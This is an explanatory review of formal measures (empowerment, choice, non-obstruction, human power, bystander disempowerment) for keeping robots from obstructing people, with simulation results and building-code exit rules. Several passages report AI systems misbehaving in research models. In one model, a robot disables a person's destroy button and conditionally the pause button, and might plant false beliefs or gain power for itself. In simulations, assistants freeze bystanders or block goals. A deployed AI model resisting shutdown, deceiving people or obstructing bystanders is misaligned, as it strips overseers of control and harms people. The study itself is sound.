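Entropy can also come from chance. If people slip on an icy floor, their future positions vary more, so entropic choice rises even though they have less control. Empowerment falls here because it subtracts the variety that the person's actions don't explain. In a world without chance, entropic choice equals empowerment calculated with the leader's usual behavior instead of the best possible spread of actions.

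Immediate choice is the easiest of the three to calculate, but it relies on the assumption that different actions always have different results. A parked robot violates this assumption, because a person in cell 3 gets the same result from walking into the robot as from standing still.

### Adding what people might want

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from people's possible goals. A *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that someone can expect to collect from state s onward. The robot has a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. They could belong to different people or represent different things one person might want, and the robot doesn't need to know how many people there are. It does its task first, and when it finishes in a state s′, it receives an extra reward:

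γ × α₂ × F(s′)

The weight α₂ is one of the "caring coefficients", which determine how much other people count relative to the robot's own task. F has three main versions:

- average: F = Σ P(V) × V(s′)
- worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) of any value function with a probability above zero
- no negative change: F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the robot started

Suppose the person in cell 1 has a 90% chance of wanting the water cooler in cell 2 and a 10% chance of wanting the exit. Reaching either is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. To someone who wants the exit, it is then worth 0.66 if the way is clear and 0 if the robot has finished in cell 4 and stays there.

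| Version of F | Robot finishes in the recess | Robot finishes in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| Worst case | 0.656 | 0 |
| No negative change, robot started in the recess | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| No negative change, robot started in cell 4 | 0.810 | 0.810 |

The average version gives the robot only a small incentive to finish elsewhere, because the person probably doesn't want to leave. The incentive is ten times as strong in the worst-case version, but a single unachievable goal can make that version useless. If the robot thinks there is a tiny chance that someone wants to go through a permanently locked door, the lowest value is zero wherever the robot finishes, so it has no incentive to keep the exit clear.

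The last row has the same problem as the impact penalties. If the robot starts in the doorway, the exit is already worth nothing, and the "no negative change" version doesn't reward the robot for improving that. The average version does reward it for moving out of the doorway, because it measures how well off people are rather than how much the robot has changed things.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a robot using the "no negative change" version might still do harm and then do just enough good to offset it. The formula partly prevents this by capping each value function separately, so that a gain on one cannot offset a loss on another. But if a single value function combines the interests of many people, a gain for one person can still hide a loss for another.

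They also point out that a robot can put off a bad final score by never finishing. They prove that it will finish if every step has a cost, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to finish from any starting state. To meet the first condition, a cleaning robot would have to lose points for every minute it worked.

The biggest limitation of this formulation for a doorway is that people act only after the robot has finished. A robot that blocks the exit for an hour while it cleans and then returns to its recess still gets the full score. In another version, everyone acts at the same time, and the robot receives a share of other people's rewards at every step. The motivating example is an agent that keeps a tool for a whole shift after it has stopped needing it, while others wait. In this version, blocking the exit for an hour lowers the robot's reward only if someone else loses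 reward during that hour, so the robot loses nothing by closing an exit that nobody tries to use.

### A test that covers every goal

Averages allow a robot to trade one goal against another. Turner, who had developed AUP around the agent's own goals, proposed a stricter criterion in 2020 that concerns a human's goals. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

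V_P(on) is how well the person would achieve goal P if they pursued it with the AI switched on, and V_P(off) is how well they would achieve it if nobody ever switched the AI on. Both depend on the person's actual abilities, so the calculation accounts for someone who is clumsy or badly informed. A robot that rolls into cell 4 makes the exit unreachable, so it fails the test even if it helps the person get to the water cooler more quickly.

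The set can't include every possible goal, since every AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI. A strict inequality would also rule out a robot that blocks a side corridor for three seconds while holding a door for a stretcher, so the test needs some tolerance for small losses. Turner offered the criterion as a way to think about what we want from AI systems, not as a rule for choosing actions, because calculating how well a person could achieve every goal is far too hard.

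The baseline is a poor fit for machines with bodies, which can block people even when they are off. A robot that is switched on in a doorway and stays there passes the test, because people are no less able to leave than they were before. Fleets cause another problem. If two robots block the same passage, one behind the other, switching on either one makes no difference while the other is there, so each passes the test even though together they keep everyone inside.

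*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later analyzed non-obstruction together with other proposals for keeping AI systems under human control. It defines a property called shutdown instructability and shows that this property prevents harm to the system's user. The result covers only the user, not everyone whose options a robot might affect.

### Human power, goal by goal

Heitzig and Potham have developed a measure for robots that share a space with several people. They introduced it as Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and derived a revised version from a list of axioms as Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The revised version starts with a person's capability C to achieve a goal g:

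C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s, and otherwise γ_h × the expected value of C one step later

C is therefore the probability that the person will achieve the goal, discounted for delay. It depends on how the person would pursue g, what other people are likely to do and what the robot will actually do. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so one goal that a person can achieve for certain counts for more than two that each have a 50% chance of success. Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2. A person who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has a power of log₂ k, which here equals their empowerment.

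Suppose there are five possible goals, one for reaching each cell, and γ_h is 0.9. The person's power is 1.78 bits when the row is clear and 1.30 bits when the robot stays in cell 4 forever. If the robot leaves after ten steps, so that the person reaches cell 4 at step 11 and the exit at step 12, their power is 1.40 bits. Unlike relative reachability, this measure therefore distinguishes a short obstruction from a long one.

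Unlike empowerment, the measure also allows for human error. If people sometimes choose badly, having more options can leave them less able to get what they want, because each extra option makes it harder to pick the right one. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, it is about six.

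### One person's loss and other people's gains

A robot among several people may have to decide whose way to block. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ (xi) is the inequality parameter. The term for a person with a lot of power is close to zero, so making that person more powerful hardly changes the total. The term for someone with little power is large.

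They prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k people from 1 bit to any amount cannot make up for reducing one other person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, the limit is three people. Suppose four people each have 1 bit, a choice between two certain outcomes. Each contributes 2^(−2), or 0.25, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them loses their bit, that person contributes 1. The other three terms shrink as those people gain bits but never reach zero, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays negative.

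A fourth beneficiary changes the result. Five people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.25. If one falls to 0 and the other four rise to 3 bits, the sum drops to 1.06, so the exchange counts as an improvement. The formula makes this trade-off explicit through ξ, but someone has to choose its value. ξ would have to be about 10 to protect one person's last bit against gains to a thousand others. The 2025 paper suggests a value of 1, which guarantees protection against gains to only one other person.

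The guarantee also applies only to a person's last bit, and people whom a robot has shut in usually have more than that. Someone in the hall with 100 cells still has more than six bits if every cell counts as a goal and delays don't matter. Heitzig and Potham note that the set of goals can distort the result if it divides some kinds of goals into many more variations than others. They suggest treating every state in the robot's model of the world as a possible goal. The designer then doesn't have to choose the goals, but the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world. A designer could instead list a few broad goals, such as leaving the building, reaching a toilet and getting help. Blocking the exit would then carry a much larger penalty, but the robot would need some understanding of what matters to people, which the method is meant to avoid.

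The last step is to combine power over time:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

Here P_t is the combined power t steps from now, γ_r is the robot's discount factor and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η (eta) makes periods of very low power count heavily, and ρ (rho) does the same for futures that turn out badly. The robot favors actions with a higher L but doesn't always choose the highest one, in case the measure is wrong.

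### How a robot with this objective would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behavior in a few small models. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation, because a command may be a mistake. If people err 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, it asks once before acting. It also makes binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The 2025 version strengthens the incentive to commit by assuming that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out.

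Commitments would be useful when a robot has stopped in a doorway, because a person who thinks it will never move may not bother to approach. A robot that had credibly promised to move whenever someone came within two meters would leave that person with more power than one that would also move but had told no one.

Other predictions are less reassuring. In one model, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is an appreciable chance that the person will destroy the robot, the robot disables the destroy button. It keeps the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness could therefore have reason to disable the control that a trapped person needs. Heitzig and Potham also say that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this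 helped them achieve their goals, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people.

They expect such a robot to follow social norms and get out of people's way, but they present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis. The argument for norms is that people plan around them. If everyone expects others to keep to the right in a corridor, a robot that keeps to the left makes their plans less likely to work.

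### When a person's actions no longer matter

A person can lose control over an outcome that remains possible. Suppose an elevator has two buttons, one for each floor, and a bystander is equally likely to press either. An observer who knows which button was pressed knows where the bystander will go, so the mutual information between button and floor is 1 bit. Then a robot running errands for its user overrides the buttons and sends the elevator to each floor half of the time. The bystander still reaches both floors equally often, but the button no longer has any effect, and the mutual information is zero.

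Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built their measure for cases like this, in which an assistant serves one person and affects another. They use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions over H steps and the resulting state. It leaves out the maximum in the earlier formula and uses the way the person actually behaves. They add this up over time, discounting later steps, to get a total J for the bystander. *Bystander disempowerment* is

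D = J(reference policy) − J(assistant's policy)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference policy is another way the same assistant could behave, such as moving at random.

Discrete choice does not detect the loss in the elevator because the number of reachable floors is still two. Franzmeyer and colleagues' conditional version of entropic choice does detect it, because the robot's action now determines the floor. Heitzig and Potham's power measure falls from 1 bit to −1 bit (with ζ = 2 and ignoring delay), because attempts at each of the two goals now succeed only half of the time.

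Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. They define a tradeoff action as one that increases the user's empowerment over time by at least a certain amount and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often, in total, the assistant chooses these actions than the reference policy does, and let ε be the most the bystander can gain from everything else. If η × δ is greater than ε, the assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, if η is 5 and δ is 0.2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit from these actions, so gains of less than 1 bit elsewhere can't make up for it.

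The theorem assumes that the losses are larger than the gains and concludes that there is a net loss, so it adds little to its assumption. It is mainly useful for directing attention to the assistant's policy. A narrow doorway lets a robot obstruct people, but whether the robot disempowers anyone depends on how often it does so.

The definition shares a weakness with entropic choice. If a bystander always heads straight for the exit, their actions never vary, so the mutual information is zero with or without the robot. Calculating the measure with varied actions avoids this, but the result no longer describes the person's actual behavior. The reference policy can also set a low standard, because a robot that moves at random in a small room will often be in someone's way. Another robot could obstruct people regularly and still do better than the reference.

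### How the measures compare

| Measure | Several people | Human error | Time horizon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | One person at a time | Ignores it | A fixed number of steps | None |
| Choice | One leader | Reflects it only through observed behavior | A fixed number of steps, or one for immediate choice | None |
| Others' value functions | Average, weighted sum or worst-off person | Depends on the value functions supplied | After the robot finishes, or throughout its task | None, or the starting state |
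| Non-obstruction | One person | Uses the person's actual ability | A chosen period, such as a year | The AI never switched on |
| Human power | A sum that favors people with little power | Includes a model of it | The whole future, with discounting | None |
| Bystander disempowerment | One bystander | Uses a fixed model of behavior | A few steps at a time, added up over the task | A reference policy |

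Accounting for several people is harder than it looks from the table. In one version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the robot multiplies each person's expected value by a caring coefficient, then maximizes the lowest result. When values are positive, a higher coefficient makes a person look better off, so the robot may give less priority to someone its designers wanted it to care about more. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the user's empowerment to the bystander's, but note that there is no agreed way to weight them and that the assistant would have to know what actions every bystander can take.

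The choice of baseline determines what a robot parked in the doorway should do. Measures without a baseline give it a reason to leave, because people have more options when it does. Such measures also give robots reasons to do much more than keep out of the way. A cleaning robot that maximized human empowerment, for example, would have a reason to stop cleaning and hold doors open all day. As a safety criterion, the measure would work better as a limit on how the robot does its job than as its goal.

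Heitzig and Potham consider a limit of this kind, which permits an action only if it isn't expected to push people's combined power below its present level over the long term. A robot already in the doorway would satisfy this limit by staying there, because the present level already includes the obstruction. The limit could instead compare people's options with what they would have if the robot's body were somewhere harmless. The person's loss of 0.74 bits would then count for as long as the robot stays in cell 4. None of the six definitions requires this comparison, although bystander disempowerment would include it if the reference policy were for the robot to go back to the recess and wait.

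## Simulations: whether trained agents keep out of the way

Researchers have trained agents on several of these measures in small simulated worlds. Agents rewarded only for their own task, or for helping one user, often took options away from others. Rewarding an agent for someone else's options usually helped, but it sometimes led the agent to block the person it was supposed to help.

### Two agents and one key

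Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their method in a grid inspired by Minecraft. Two agents start in the same corner, and each has to make a box and leave. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, and there is only one key. An agent that has finished with the key can drop it at one of two marked spots or walk out with it. Agents lose 1 point per step, and the second agent loses another 100 if it can't finish because the key is gone.

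The first agent learns by trial and error, and its reward includes the second agent's reward multiplied by a weight. The second agent follows a fixed script. If it has everything but the key, it waits at one of the marked spots. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three kinds of behavior, depending on the weight.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
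|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. An agent therefore needs very little concern for others to act considerately when doing so barely lowers its own reward. Raising the weight above 1 only changes which agent waits, since the two rewards add up to −58 either way.

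The threshold depends on the penalty the researchers chose for being unable to finish. If the penalty were 20 points instead of 100, returning the key would save the second agent only 10 points, and the weight would have to exceed 1/10. A designer would similarly have to decide how bad it is for a person to be stuck behind a robot.

Too much concern for one agent can also make the learning agent obstruct another. In a second example, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on agent 2's reward, the learning agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way too. At that weight, keeping one agent out of the garden is worth 200 points to the learning agent, far more than the points lost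 to the fence and the detour.

### Blocking a corridor to preserve choice

The agent with the key was given the other agent's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper that wasn't given the goal of the other agent, the leader, and was rewarded only for how much choice the leader had. They first trained the leader to fetch an apple while the helper moved at random, then fixed the leader's behavior and trained the helper.

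In the Door grid, the apple is behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In the Dead End grid, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor, which the helper can block by standing at the entrance. Franzmeyer and colleagues measured choice 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead and gave the helper a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a long horizon, the helper held the door open in the Door grid and stood well out of the way in the Dead End grid. With the same discount factor and a short horizon, it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple. All ten runs of each setting gave the same result.

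The helper blocked the corridor because, over a short horizon, the leader has less choice there than in the open. An agent in an open part of the grid has five possible moves, including standing still. In a corridor it has three, and at the dead end only two. If all moves are equally likely, these correspond to 2.32, 1.58 and 1 bit of choice one step ahead. Every step that the leader spends in the corridor therefore lowers the helper's reward. Blocking the entrance reduces that reward very little, because with a one-step horizon the lost move counts only when the leader is right next to the entrance. With the higher discount factor, the leader's later choices count for more, so the helper has a reason to get into position early.

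With a horizon of 12 steps, the leader can reach the whole grid from any cell. Being in the corridor no longer lowers the leader's score, while a helper at the entrance cuts off several cells, so the same reward now favors standing aside. A robot in a building that looked only a few seconds ahead could make the short-horizon mistake by keeping people out of an elevator, because a person inside has almost no room to move.

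The same researchers also tried the simplest measure, the variety in the leader's next move, in two larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper learned to cooperate about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In the other, a game of tag in continuous space, three helpers learned to defend a leader from three chasers and did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. This is probably because the leader's choice changes at every step, while its reward changes mainly when a chaser catches it. More possible moves nearly always help someone being chased, so tag is an easier test than the Dead End. The helpers' reward also leaves out the chasers' options, which is reasonable in a game of tag but would be a problem if the chasers were passersby.

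### Assistants that increase a person's control

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had earlier trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In their grid, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. The researchers compared this assistant with one that guessed the person's goal from their movements. They ran 100 trials with the person boxed in at the center of the grid.

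| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all cells | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistants no new movements to learn from, so they never corrected the mistake. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but the person needed more steps to reach the goal.

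The method did less well in the Door and Dead End grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 or 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. They suspect this is because the quick estimate of empowerment used in practice includes some of the helper's own options.

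Du and colleagues also tested their method with 20 people, who played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change their commands but didn't know where the flags were. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded only for successful landings and 50 with one that also received a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was a faster substitute for empowerment, calculated by simulating ten random flights and measuring how widely their end points varied. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

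When the researchers set the weight of the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. They attribute this to putting too much priority on stability. The result also resembles the blocked corridor, since a craft that has landed has nowhere else to go, just as a leader at the end of a corridor has few moves left. Using one option often means giving up others, and an agent rewarded for the number of options people have may try to stop them from doing so.

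The study shows that this kind of reward can help real people, but all of them were users sharing the controls with the copilot. There were no bystanders, and the copilot had no separate body that could get in anyone's way.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings and tests it in harder versions of the grid with the trapped person and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper also proves that increasing empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second condition fits buildings poorly, because the exit matters more than any other single spot.

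### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Yang and colleagues added a bystander whom the assistant has no reason to help. In their test suite, Disempower-Grid, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5×5 grid containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell, earn a point on arrival and then get a new random goal. The assistant learns either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

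Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. Two types had bodies and could move only the boxes next to them. The other two had no body and could move any box, and one of these could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, compared with an assistant acting at random.

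| Assistant | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body, can push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body, can push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| No body, can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, can move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference only for the assistants without bodies. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and removed it by freezing the bystander. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. For assistants with bodies, which are most like robots, the differences between the two objectives were small enough to be due to chance.

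The percentages don't show how serious the losses were, because any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts, however small. If we compared one random assistant with another, estimation errors alone would produce a drop in about half of the layouts, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The layouts also aren't typical rooms, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them. The empowerment calculation looks only three steps ahead and assumes that all three agents move at random, so it reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and its own body more than what the assistant will do next.

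Individual cases are more informative. The researchers looked closely at layouts with the largest losses and found a different mechanism for each type of assistant:

- The assistant that could only push moved boxes toward the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened only when the assistant's reward was the user's empowerment.
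- The assistant that could push and pull arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. The results varied a lot between training runs, so this behavior didn't develop consistently.
- The assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box.
- The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

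The first case is the simulated equivalent of a robot parked in a doorway. The assistant received neither a reward nor a penalty for obstructing the bystander. In the third case the assistant caused the loss by failing to help. An impact penalty that compares actions with doing nothing would not count this loss, but it counts here because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box by accident. Whether a robot should have a duty to free people it didn't trap is a separate question from whether it should avoid trapping people.

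As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the combined reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

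The remedy therefore hurt task performance more than returning the key did in the experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, where it took one extra step. One likely reason is that the combined reward, unlike a limit on obstruction, also encourages the assistant to spend time helping the bystander.

### Pedestrians crossing a circle

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot trained in simulation to navigate among moving pedestrians. Its reward included the pedestrians' empowerment, so that it would disturb them as little as possible. The paper compares the robot with other navigation methods and concludes that this reward can produce socially acceptable navigation without hand-written social rules.

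*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used human empowerment to grade robots rather than to train them. In the simulator, a robot and several pedestrians start on a circle and try to reach the opposite side, so they meet near the middle. The pedestrians follow a standard collision-avoidance program. The researchers ran 500 trials for each of four robot policies, including one that drives in a straight line at constant speed and two trained by reinforcement learning.

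Empowerment fell as everyone approached the center and recovered as they moved apart. It was also lower in larger crowds. Baddam and colleagues compared it with a discomfort score, which stayed at zero for most of an example trial and jumped when people came very close. Empowerment changed gradually, so it showed people losing room to move before a close encounter.

The straight-line policy and one of the learned policies also each differed significantly from all the others on this metric. However, a high score doesn't mean that a robot behaves well. The researchers included failed trials and acknowledge that a policy with a low success rate can still have high average empowerment. The straight-line robot reached its destination without a collision in only 5% of trials. Since a trial ends at a collision, the average leaves out whatever would have happened to people afterward.

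The score is averaged over time and over all pedestrians, so one trapped person in a large crowd would barely affect it. It covers only one step ahead, so it would not detect a robot blocking a distant exit. It also doesn't separate the robot's effect from the restrictions pedestrians place on one another. Researchers could separate the two by repeating each trial without the robot, a comparison that impact penalties also lack. Baddam and colleagues say user studies are still needed to test whether the metric matches how people experience a robot.

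### What small grids and scripted people cannot show

Simulated people are much less resourceful than real ones. When the assistant in Disempower-Grid stood on the bystander's goal, the bystander kept trying to get there. A real person might ask the robot to move, push it aside, fetch a member of staff or give up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt to repeated disempowerment, which their experiments don't model. Adaptation could make obstruction less serious, but it could also make obstruction harder to detect. If pedestrians learn to walk around a robot, they will collide with it less often even though it is still in their way.

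The simulations also leave out much of what makes some obstructions worse than others. Goals in Disempower-Grid appear at random, so a blocked cell is never the only way out of a fire. The simulated people in each experiment all move the same way, and none of them uses a wheelchair or carries a stretcher. The agents also receive accurate information about where everyone is, while a real robot may not detect a person waiting behind a closed door.

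Space is especially unrealistic in a grid, where an agent fills a whole cell and a route is either open or closed. A real robot can block half a doorway, leaving enough room for one person to squeeze past but not another. The game of tag and the circle of pedestrians allow continuous movement, but neither tests how much room a person needs to get through a door.

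## Building codes: how exits are kept usable

Building codes deal with half-blocked doorways by measuring routes in inches, and they treat a blocked exit as a violation even if no one has been hurt. The U.S. Department of Labor (2019) announced that its inspectors had cited the delivery company UPS for obstructing exit routes at a distribution center in Ohio. Packages had piled up in the aisles, a piece of unloading equipment permanently narrowed one route, and some routes were only seven inches wide. The announcement doesn't mention a fire or an injury, but the department proposed penalties of $208,603, which UPS contested.

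### The duty to keep exits clear

A *means of egress* is the continuous, unobstructed route from any point in a building to a public way outside. It has three parts, and a robot can block any of them. The International Code Council's *2021 IBC Means of Egress* (2023), a training course on the International Building Code (IBC), lists them as the exit access (such as the aisles of a room and the corridor beyond), the exit (such as an enclosed stairway) and the exit discharge, which leads from the exit to the street.

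The inspectors in Ohio worked for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Its current rule, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes*, requires exit routes to be "free and unobstructed" and prohibits placing materials or equipment in them "either permanently or temporarily". The ban on temporary obstructions matters for robots because a robot in a doorway is nearly always there temporarily.

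Most other American rules come from model codes, which states and cities adopt and often amend. The main ones are the IBC, the related International Fire Code, and the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 101. NFPA 101 prohibits furnishings, decorations "or other objects" from obstructing an exit, as quoted in iDigHardware's *Egress route or storage space* (2016). iDigHardware also reports that the International Fire Code requires exits to stay free of anything that would prevent their "full instant use" whenever the area they serve is occupied. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *IFC Chapter 10 Means of Egress*, a fire official who finds a dangerous obstruction can stop an event until someone clears it.

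England and Wales have a similar duty. Article 14 of the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 requires whoever is responsible for a building to keep emergency routes and exits clear at all times, where this is necessary for people's safety. The number and size of exits must be adequate for the most people who may be present at once, though the article sets no specific width. Breaking this duty is a crime if it puts someone at risk of death or serious injury in a fire, even if no fire starts. The order protects anyone lawfully in the building, including bystanders as well as staff.

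These rules prohibit obstruction because it can lead to injury, not because it is bad in itself. Canada's National Research Council (NRC), which publishes the country's model building code, justifies one of its exit requirements by reasoning that an exit may become obstructed, that the obstruction may delay an evacuation, and that the delay may harm people. Regulators intervene before an exit is obstructed because by the time people are being harmed, it is too late to clear it. This reasoning gives robot designers a fairly modest argument for protecting people's options, since it relies only on the aim of preventing injury.

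### How many exits a room needs

Codes start with an *occupant load*, the number of people for whom a space must have exits. For rooms without fixed seats, designers divide the floor area by a standard allowance per person, so they don't have to predict who will be there on a given evening or where those people will want to go. The International Code Council's *2025 Oregon Fire Code* (2025), which reproduces much of the IBC's chapter on exits, allows 15 square feet per person in a room with tables and chairs and 7 in a room with only chairs. A 60-by-75-foot hall therefore has an occupant load of 300 as a dining room, but more than 640 with rows of chairs.

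The occupant load determines the minimum number of exits. Under the 2021 IBC, most assembly rooms and offices need at least two once the load exceeds 49, as SGH's *Spark Notes* (2025) explains. Any space needs three exits for 501 to 1,000 people and four above that. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires at least two exit routes in a workplace, and more if two would not let everyone leave safely, but it allows one if everyone could safely use it.

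A second exit is of little use if the same fire blocks both, so the IBC also requires distance between them. When a room needs two exits, the distance must normally be at least half the room's longest diagonal, or a third if the building has sprinklers throughout. The 60-by-75-foot hall has a diagonal of about 96 feet, so its exits must be at least 48 feet apart without sprinklers or 32 feet apart with them. One robot could hardly block both exits, but two could, and so could a fault that stopped every robot in the fleet where it stood.

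The requirement for a second exit has exceptions, and the 2027 IBC widens one of them. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) expected this edition to appear in September 2026. It allows some four-story apartment buildings to have a single exit, which the International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* describes as conditional on specific safeguards. Under the 2021 edition, the fourth story of an apartment building always needed more than one exit. A robot that broke down on the stairs of a single-exit building would leave the residents above it with no other way out.

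### How wide the exits must be

Exits also have to be wide enough for the people who share them. The IBC requires 0.2 inches of width per person for doors, corridors and ramps, and 0.3 inches per person for stairs. In most buildings, having both sprinklers and a voice alarm system lowers these figures to 0.15 and 0.2 inches. New York City's *Means of Egress Sizing* keeps the higher figures and omits this reduction.

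The factor of a fifth of an inch per person reflects how many people can pass through an opening one after another, so a 32-inch door serves 160 people. NFPA 101 used to measure exits in units of 22 inches, roughly the width of an adult's shoulders, and allowed 100 people per unit for a level exit. The modern factor replaces these steps with a continuous scale, which works for ordinary doors but not for gaps too narrow for a person to enter.

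Each part of an exit route must also meet a fixed minimum width, however few people use it. Doors generally need a clear width of 32 inches, as iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Opening Force and Operable Force* (2021) shows, and hospital doors used to move beds need 41.5. Corridors usually need 44 inches, or 36 if they serve fewer than 50 people. OSHA requires only 28 inches for the route leading to an exit.

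Because an exit may fail, the IBC also requires a space with several exits to keep at least half of its required capacity after losing any one of them. For example, a hall for 480 people needs 96 inches of exit width. If it has one opening of 100 inches and one door of 32, the total is more than enough, but losing the opening would leave only a third of the requirement, so the design fails. MeyerFire's *How to determine the number and size of required exits?* restates the rule as a limit, under which designers may not count any one exit for more than half of the required capacity, and any width beyond that at the larger exit adds nothing.

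Other limits concern how far people have to walk. *Travel distance* is the length of the path a person would walk, around furniture, from the most remote point of a space to the entrance of the nearest exit. The *common path* is the first part of that path, before the person can choose between two separate exits. The IBC usually limits the common path to 75 feet in assembly rooms. NFPA 101 limits it to 20 feet in rooms for 50 or more people, according to J. J. Keller's *How many exits does a work area need?*.

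A *dead end* is a stretch of corridor that leads to no exit, so people who walk into it have to turn back. The IBC generally limits dead ends to 20 feet, or 50 feet in many buildings with sprinklers. A robot can create a much longer one by blocking an exit. If a 100-foot corridor has an exit at each end and a robot blocks one of them, the corridor's plan would still show two exits, but somebody could walk the whole length in smoke, find the robot and have to walk all the way back.

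### A room for 300 people and a robot in one exit

The 60-by-75-foot dining hall needs two exits and, at 0.2 inches per person for 300 people, 60 inches of exit width. Two 32-inch doors provide 64 inches, so the room complies. A 24-inch-wide delivery robot that stops in one of the doorways leaves an 8-inch gap if it stands against one side, or 4 inches on each side if it stands in the middle. At 0.2 inches per person, the 8-inch gap would serve 40 people, but hardly anyone could get through it.

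The other door still provides 32 inches, slightly more than half the required width, which is enough for 160 people at the code's rate. All 300 can still leave through it, but it will take them twice as long if people leave at a rate proportional to exit width. The result depends heavily on how much spare width the room had.

| Exits from the room | Total width | Width left with the robot in one exit | People served by that width |
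|---|---|---|---|
| Two single doors of 32 inches | 64 inches | 32 inches | 160 |
| Three single doors of 32 inches | 96 inches | 64 inches | 320 |
| Two double doors of 64 inches, robot against one side | 128 inches | 104 inches | 520 |
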